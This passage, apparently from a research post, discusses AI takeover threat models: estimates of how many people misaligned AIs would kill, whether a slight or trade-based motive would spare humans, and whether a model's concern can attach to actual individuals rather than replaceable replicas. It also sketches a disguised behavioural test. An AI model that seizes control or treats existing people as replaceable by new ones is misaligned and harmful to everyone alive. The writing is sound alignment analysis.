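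We also can't learn much about which reading is likely by counting them. An AI able to carry out any of these plans would know that most people would hate them. Christiano asked whether it would care about that, at least slightly. If it would, most of the plans on the list are ruled out at once, because the people concerned would object. The remaining plans, which Soares had already described, are ones that people would accept at every stage.

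Editing also threatens identity. If the AI rewires Ruth's brain so that she has different loyalties and no memory of her brother, she survives on the biological view but perhaps not on the psychological one. Even if she survives, Omar gets at most half of what he wanted.

One participant in the wider debate suggested that people do not want to change everything they love. Dog lovers have bred dogs to be prettier and more obedient, and many patriots would change a good deal of their country's culture if they could. But few people, even with godlike power, would rebuild their friends in a more pleasing form. The participant expected an AI, at best, to care about us as we care about animals or cultures. The trouble, if that is right, is that the AI would value humans for features it could improve. We also have views about how our friends should change, but we usually leave the decision to them.

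In a footnote to the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares allow that people might one day build an AI with the right kind of care, one whose goal "points at" humanity in particular and at what humans are trying to do. They doubt that current training methods could produce one.

### How many people might die

In his notes, Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50 percent of the people now alive would die in expectation. He puts the chance of literal extinction in that case at about 25 percent.

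| What causes the deaths | Chance of extinction | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion makes the Earth uninhabitable | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die |
| The AI wants to kill people, or do something equivalent to them | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself, if expansion has not already caused extinction | 5% | about 25% of people die in expectation |
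| All causes together | about 25% | about 50% of people die in expectation |

The last row combines the 25 percent chance that everyone dies with a 75 percent chance that humanity survives but loses about 35 percent of its people. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.35 gives about another 25 percent.

Slight concern mainly affects the first row. Greenblatt thinks it about 85 percent likely that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because they cared or because someone else would pay them to. He gives about a 20 percent chance that such a motive would not be enough. The AIs might be too impatient to accept even a month's delay, they might be unable to delay because they were racing one another, or they might never get round to such a minor priority. That leaves around a 70 percent chance that a small motive exists and is enough.

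Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the comments on his notes, he put the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of humanity, or do something as bad to them, at perhaps 35 percent. He still put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent, though he said this depended heavily on what counted. He saw only a 35 percent chance that the AIs would care enough about keeping humans alive, for its own sake, to devote more than a ten-billionth of their resources to it. He was more hopeful about trade, which he thought had a 75 percent chance of providing enough incentive, as long as the AIs cared about such trades and nobody else was offering more for a different outcome.

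If much of the hope lies in trade, Ruth's survival depends on what the buyers want. One reader of the notes argued that aliens would have to be not just kind in general but sad that humans did not exist, in a way that a trillion happy beings elsewhere could not make up for. Even that sadness would protect humanity more reliably than Ruth, since aliens who missed humans might be content with new ones. Nobody has any evidence about what such buyers would want, so the 75 percent can only be a guess.

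Greenblatt defines extinction as every human dying because of the takeover within 300 years of it. He sets aside the possibility that an AI later makes or simulates humans who do not really derive from anyone now living, so Mei's generation would not improve his figures. In some earlier estimates, posted under Soares's essay, he also did not count it as killing if an AI let everyone live out a normal lifespan and then let humanity end. That outcome would largely satisfy someone who cares about the people now alive, but it would be a disaster for anyone who cares about the human lineage.

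How an AI with a slight concern for humans would treat them depends on how slight the concern is. Greenblatt thinks that keeping people only as uploads would take the fewest resources, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Keeping them physically alive would take more, and preserving the Earth would take more again, though probably less than a billionth. An AI with a small concern for Ruth herself might therefore boil the oceans and put her in a shelter. If its concern were smaller still, it might scan her brain instead, and then it would matter whether an emulation would be Ruth. Christiano similarly told Soares that the possibility of stored brains was important if the AI's kindness amounted to a trillionth, but that at a billionth he saw no need for the humans to die at all.

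These figures are all uncertain. Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and he doesn't think moving from 25 to 90 percent should usually change what anyone does. Another reader estimated that a takeover would kill about 89 percent of people in expectation. He thought an AI would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone, much as most airliner accidents kill nobody but many of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

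### Peaches and apples

Greenblatt's estimates assume that an AI that cares slightly about humans would spend a small share of its resources on them. One commenter called this a fallacy. Suppose the AI had to give up one galaxy out of a billion to preserve the Earth. It could do a great deal with the galaxy's hundred billion or so stars, even though they are only a billionth of the total. Similarly, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than filling one percent of the pantry with apples.

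The disagreement is about what "slightly" measures. Let c be the cost of sparing humanity, in galaxies.

- If the AI puts a fixed value v on sparing humanity, also measured in galaxies, it spares us when v > c. It makes no difference how many galaxies it has.
- If the AI sets aside a fixed share s of everything it has, and it has N galaxies, it spares us when s × N > c. The richer it is, the better our chances.

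A reader of Greenblatt's notes gives the example of an AI that loses 1 unit of value for each living human it kills, gains 10 units from a star that humans use, and gains 1,000 from a star that it uses itself. Killing all eight billion people would lose it eight billion units, as much as it would gain from using eight million stars. It would therefore give up the whole solar system to avoid killing us, although it would never give us a star merely to enjoy. But a galaxy of a hundred billion stars is worth more than ten thousand times as much to it as all our lives. If it had to give up a galaxy to spare us, this AI would kill everyone, even though it cares about people now alive and not about replacements.

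Greenblatt replied that he had meant a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources on something even after learning that one is extremely rich, which he found a natural way to care. He would call the peaches-and-apples kind of caring a slight preference. The commenter agreed that Greenblatt's description fits many people, and perhaps minds made up of several competing parts, but thought it did not fit a typical AI trained by trial and error well. Someone else thought it absurd to expect an advanced mind to be so insensitive to amounts. Greenblatt did not think it obvious that advanced minds would care only about the final arrangement of matter and always consider twice as much of something twice as good.

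The commenter also worried that, if small motives count, the AI may have many other small motives concerning the Earth. It might want to make the Earth beautiful, or as law-abiding as possible, or full of rewarding work for a personal assistant, and any of these could be fatal to us. Greenblatt answered that it would take fairly few resources to keep people alive while doing something else with the planet. That is true if the AI cares about the people alive now, but if it wants only a law-abiding population, it might find a different one easier to work with.

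The argument about peaches would not apply to an AI that treated killing as something it must not do, whatever the gain. Such an AI would not be weighing our survival against other uses of its resources, so it wouldn't matter how much our survival required or how much the AI had. Most people think of murder roughly this way. But the rule would have to cover more than direct killing, because an AI could freeze Ruth without attacking anybody, just by closing the gap in its solar collectors.

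## What could tie a trained model's concern to actual people

So far we have stipulated what the AI wants, but developers don't write wants directly into a real language model. They first train it on human text, then reward it when human raters judge that it has treated users well. Suppose this leaves the model with some concern for people, and Ruth is one of its users. Is the concern about Ruth, or about whoever fits a concept the model has learned?

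The reward alone cannot settle this. Training might produce either of these goals:

- Of each user, the model wishes that he or she do well.
- The model wishes that there be users who do well.

In training, nobody offers the model a happier user in exchange for the one it has, so both goals lead to the same answers and earn the same reward. Text alone doesn't help much either. In *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would adopt preferences just because its training text mentions them. They think that tendency may be a human quirk related to peer pressure. If an AI did adopt a preference that way, it would presumably prefer whatever fits the concept. Something else would have to tie the concern to Ruth, and her name is the obvious candidate.

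### Whether a model's words refer to anyone

*Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) compares two ways of producing the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Ants that happened to trace it while crawling through sand would have said nothing. But if a student called Luke read it in a one-line article and texted it to a friend, he would have said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Luke's use of the name refers to Peano because of the name's history, as on Kripke's account.

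A language model trained on the same article takes in a word with the same history. Mandelkern and Linzen therefore reject the argument that a model's words cannot refer because the model has had access only to text. They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and knows the world only through text on a screen. Most people would accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. Whether a model can do so depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers in the relevant sense, which Mandelkern and Linzen leave open.

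Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that speakers can borrow a name only if they intend to use it as others do. They take this from Kripke, who remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be using it for the emperor. They argue that a model has no such intention because it learns to predict fragments of text, so if it intends anything, it intends to get the next fragment right. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipated this objection and grant that reference may require such an intention. But they say it must be simple enough for a small child to have, and they don't think anyone has shown that models lack it.

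Other philosophers try to explain reference without the intention. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever hold that a model's words refer, and that philosophers of language should stop modelling everything on human speakers. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024), argue that a model's word "Shakespeare" can refer derivatively, through a causal chain back to someone's original inscription, much as the words on a copied page do.

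Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, think the ordinary theory of human language already covers chatbots, because it takes little for words to have a meaning. Their main example is a conversation in which the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. ChatGPT called one of them "a stunning piece" without having retrieved it. Stone and Stojnić point out that we can fault this reply only if its words were about her essay.

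*Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, also from 2026, objects that reference looks too thin if it requires only a historical link between a word and an object. It reports a stricter view, from Coelho Mollo and Millière, on which a model's internal states must carry information about a thing and have been selected for carrying that information. The dispute is far from settled. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), language-processing researchers surveyed in 2022 split about evenly on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in any non-trivial sense.

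Even the most generous of these views does little to show that a model cares about Ruth. If ChatGPT's words could be about an essay it had never opened, then "I hope Ruth recovers" can be about Ruth even if nothing in the model is concerned with whether she does. Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish between whether the words refer and whether the model does.

Two people can also easily share a name. *When Names Cross Scripts* gave five models historical records from the Mongol world, including five pairs of different people with identical names. All five models got every pair wrong when they had only the names. They did much better with passages that supplied dates, relatives and political setting. One model then got four pairs right and declined to answer on the fifth. But a replica of Ruth would share her name, her relatives and every date up to the day she was copied. Later writers would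 call both women "Ruth", and a model trained on their writing would have to use context to tell them apart.

### What a model stores about one person

Some researchers prefer to examine a model's internal activity rather than argue about its words. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks that activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. They tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models on basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted something as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

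Some components were active almost only for known things and others almost only for unknown ones. "LeBron James" activated a known-entity component, while the invented player "Wilson Brown" and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity one. When Ferrando and colleagues amplified the unknown-entity component, the smaller model refused to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous player. Amplifying the known-entity component made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown. These components affect what the model does, but they track only whether something is familiar, and the one that responds to LeBron James also responds to "Yellow Submarine".

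*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' internal states at different mentions of people, places and teams to find out whether the models keep individuals apart. It scored how well mentions of the same thing clustered together and away from mentions of other things, with 1 meaning perfect separation. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 when several things shared a name, and 0.66 to 0.8 when one thing had several names. In Llama 2, one of the five models, the score for shared names rose from 0.38 at the input to 0.87 eight layers later. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the American state were mixed together at the input but clearly apart by the eighth layer.

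This undercuts one of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's arguments, that a model encodes "bat" in the same way whether the text is about animals or cricket. The encoding is the same at the input, but within a few layers it differs depending on the context. Their argument about intentions still stands, because a model can sort mentions correctly without intending anything.

In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) studied single neurons. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other things, they gave a model prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and picked the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently. They then intervened on that neuron in two ways.

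| Intervention, in the model Qwen2.5-7B | Result |
|---|---|
| Reverse the activity of Barack Obama's neuron | Recall about Obama falls from 1.0 to 0.12; recall about Trump stays at 0.996 |
| Do the same for all 200 neurons | 131 show a loss specific to their own person or thing |
| Replace the name in a question with "X" and activate the matching neuron | A correct answer is among the model's top five guesses in 63.3% of 109 cases |
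| The same, with a neuron that belongs to something else | 1.8% |

The model could already answer all 109 questions when it saw the name. Most misspellings of Obama's name led to the same neuron, so the neuron seems to represent the man rather than a particular string of letters. The effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models. All of these models are smaller and older than the ones most people now talk to, and probably none of them has a neuron specific to an ordinary woman like Ruth.

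The people in this experiment include Thor, whose neuron passed the suppression test, so a model can evidently have a working internal label for an individual who does not exist. Helen of Troy and the city of Troy share a neuron.

These experiments measured whether a model could recall facts, not whether it had concern for anyone. A debt collector can keep a file full of facts about Ruth without being concerned for her. Similarly, a model might keep a detailed representation of Ruth because it helps to predict her next message or sell her something. To show that the model is concerned for Ruth, researchers would have to find that the representation affects what the model tries to bring about. For example, they might find that suppressing it makes the model stop protecting Ruth but continue protecting Omar. Even then, they wouldn't know whether the model would give the same protection to a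 replica of Ruth who activated the same representation.

### Talking to Ruth and remembering her

When Ruth types a message, she affects the model directly, as a sitter affects a photograph. If the model then has some concern for "you", there is a good case that the concern is about her. But if the model keeps no memory between conversations, its reply depends only on the text in front of it and on chance. If Ruth and her replica send the same message, each possible reply is equally likely for both. The model's concern may be about a different woman in each conversation, but it cannot systematically treat them differently.

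Training doesn't favour Ruth either, because rewarding a good conversation with her adjusts the same model that will talk to Omar. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that selection helps determine what an internal state represents, rewarding a model for treating users well should produce states that track whether a user is confused, upset or satisfied. It would do little to produce states that track whether this is the same user as yesterday.

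Memory could tie a model's concern to a particular person. Suppose the model keeps a file saying that Ruth has a bad knee and a brother called Omar, and asks her about both. The file is about Ruth because the information came from her. But the model matches the file to a user by a password, or by how well the user's remarks fit the notes. If Omar logs in as Ruth after her death, the model may take him for her and ask about his knee. A replica of Ruth could also be taken for her, since it would know the password and remember the knee.

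A file can record that a scanner duplicated Ruth on Tuesday, which neither a name nor a single conversation would reveal. A model with that record could treat the two resulting women differently if it cared which was which.

### "Existing", "now" and "these"

Developers might try to tie a model's concern to actual people with an instruction such as "Care about the people who exist now". The instruction's effect depends on which time "now" refers to. Let t₀ be the day the developers write it.

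- Fixed list: at every later time, the AI wishes well to everyone who was alive at t₀.
- Updated list: at every later time t, the AI wishes well to everyone alive at t.

If Ruth dies and the machines in the vault make Mei, the fixed list still includes Ruth but not Mei. The updated list has Mei instead of Ruth, so an AI that checked it afterwards would find nobody missing. A model that rereads the instruction in each conversation will naturally take "now" to mean the moment of reading, so it will use the updated list.

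The fixed list leaves out every child born after t₀. Developers could instead add people as they are born and never remove anyone. The AI then could not count Mei as making up for Ruth. But whether Ruth's emulation is the woman on the list would still depend on the theories of identity that divided Omar's advisers, not on any date.

The phrase "these people" picks out particular people only if somebody uses it to point to them. Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that a word like "he" may refer back to a name in the text or to somebody the speaker has in mind, and they think that only the speaker's intention decides which. On this view, "these" refers to nobody when a model without such intentions uses it. A model that has them still needs some way to recognise the same people later. A list of names or a set of photographs would let it recognise Ruth, but the model could also mistake her replica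 for her.

### Wishes that depend on a picture of the world

All four candidates face a more general difficulty, which AI researchers call the *pointers problem*. People's values are about things in the world, but people can state them only in terms of their own picture of it. Someone who wants strangers to be happy has to infer whether they are, because she never observes their happiness. To serve her wish, an AI has to work out what in the world her inference is about.

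In a simple mathematical version, a person's utility u depends on many things she cannot see, and she chooses the action she estimates has the highest expected utility, E[u]. An AI that learns from her choices learns about that estimate. Suppose it asks her to rank several possible worlds from pictures. One world contains a massacre, and she notices it only when the pictures include news reports of mass graves. The AI may conclude that she prefers massacres to stay out of the news. Sometimes the thing a person cares about does not exist, as when somebody wants ghosts to be happy, and then the AI has nothing to find.

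Omar's wish for Ruth to flourish has the same structure. In his picture of the world there is one Ruth, with a face, a voice, a set of memories and an unbroken history. These have always gone together, so nothing he has done shows which of them his wish depends on. An AI that has learned his wish from his behaviour could attach it to the face and the memories, in which case a replica of Ruth would satisfy it, or to the history, in which case a replica would not. More data of the same kind would not show which is correct, because all these features would still occur together.

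One response to the pointers problem is that people should settle the answer themselves. They already revise their picture of the world when something in it turns out not to exist, and an AI could learn which revisions they would endorse. This seems right for ghosts, but for Ruth it means asking Omar, who may not know. Still, an AI that was unsure what Omar meant would have a good reason to keep the original Ruth alive, because she counts as Ruth on every theory, while a replica or an emulation counts only on some.

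### Wishes about "my own kind"

A *de se* wish (Latin for "about oneself") is about whoever has it, thought of as "I". If Omar and Ines each wish "that I be safe", they wish for different things. One contributor to online debates about AI argues that human values are largely of this type and would be about something else if an AI copied them. For example, if Omar wishes that his own kind flourish, his wish is about humans, but an AI that copied it would wish for AIs to flourish.

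The argument concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a method by which an AI infers people's values from their behaviour. The AI observes that people mostly care about human suffering, and it has three ways to explain this:

- People care about humans in particular. The contributor finds this implausible, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if people had picked, out of all the species on Earth, their own.
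- People care about whatever has certain qualities, and humans have them. An AI that adopted this value might find that AIs have the qualities to a higher degree.
- People care about their own kind, as evolutionary theory would predict. An AI that adopted this value would care about AIs.

The contributor calls the first explanation de re, but it ties an AI's concern to a species. That concern would not stop the AI from replacing Ruth with Mei.

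The coincidence looks less remarkable if we separate where a concern came from from what it is about, as Grau did for love. Evolution may well explain why Omar loves his sister Ruth, but his wish is still about her. An AI can also learn what Omar wants without coming to want the corresponding thing for itself, just as a nurse can learn that a patient misses his mother without starting to miss her own.

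The argument is stronger against training by imitation. People often write "we" and "our children", and a model learns to continue such sentences from the writer's point of view. No one knows whether a concern learned this way would stay directed at humans or shift to whatever the model came to count as "we". The contributor suspects that an AI might be unable to share human values fully unless people accepted it as human, which would change whom "we" covers.

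### Whom Claude's constitution mentions

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character it wants them to have. Askell and Carlsmith open *Claude's constitution* with the hope that the people who create AI models can help them "embody the best in humanity". This phrase refers to humanity as a whole, and describes what the models should be like more than whom they should look after.

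The constitution is more specific about helpfulness. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's post announcing it, lists Claude's "principals" as Anthropic itself, the operators who build products on its models, and the end users. "Operator" and "user" are roles, and whoever occupies the role gets the help. If Ruth's replica opened an account, she would be a user just as Ruth was. As with the emergency doctor's rule, that does not make the concern de dicto. The wording fits both goals from the start of this section, and training might produce either.

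### A test with a patient and a newcomer

A behavioural test has to offer the model a choice on which the two goals come apart. Suppose a model manages the budget of a simulated hospital. It has talked to Ruth for a month and kept notes. She is ill, and with treatment she would live another twenty years in fair health. The same money could instead buy somebody else twenty years in slightly better health. The somebody else varies:

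| If the money does not go to Ruth, it will | A model that wants there to be flourishing people | A model that cares about each existing person equally | A model attached to Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| treat a stranger who is also ill | chooses the stranger | chooses the stranger | chooses Ruth |
| create a newcomer after Ruth's death | chooses the newcomer | chooses Ruth | chooses Ruth |
| create a replica of Ruth after her death | chooses the replica | chooses Ruth, unless it thinks the replica would be Ruth | chooses Ruth, unless it thinks the replica would be Ruth |

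The first row is included because a model might refuse to let any patient die, whatever the alternative. If it gives up Ruth for the stranger but not for the newcomer, it has no such general rule, and it treats people who already exist as irreplaceable by people who don't. This is roughly what Christiano called kindness. The newcomer is a better test than the replica because nobody thinks the newcomer is Ruth.

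A further test would use two women who both remember being Ruth, after a mix-up in the records. The model could spend part of the budget to find out which of them it had known, although the answer wouldn't affect how well either woman did. A model attached to Ruth should sometimes do this, but one that only wanted there to be flourishing people never should.

Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind on a language model. The results would need careful interpretation, because the model's training text contains a great deal about replicas and the model might repeat what people usually say about them. It might also recognise the hospital scenario as a test. Researchers could reduce both problems by never using the word "replica", hiding the choice among hundreds of routine decisions, and varying how much healthier the newcomer would be to see how large an advantage it takes before the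 model gives up Ruth.
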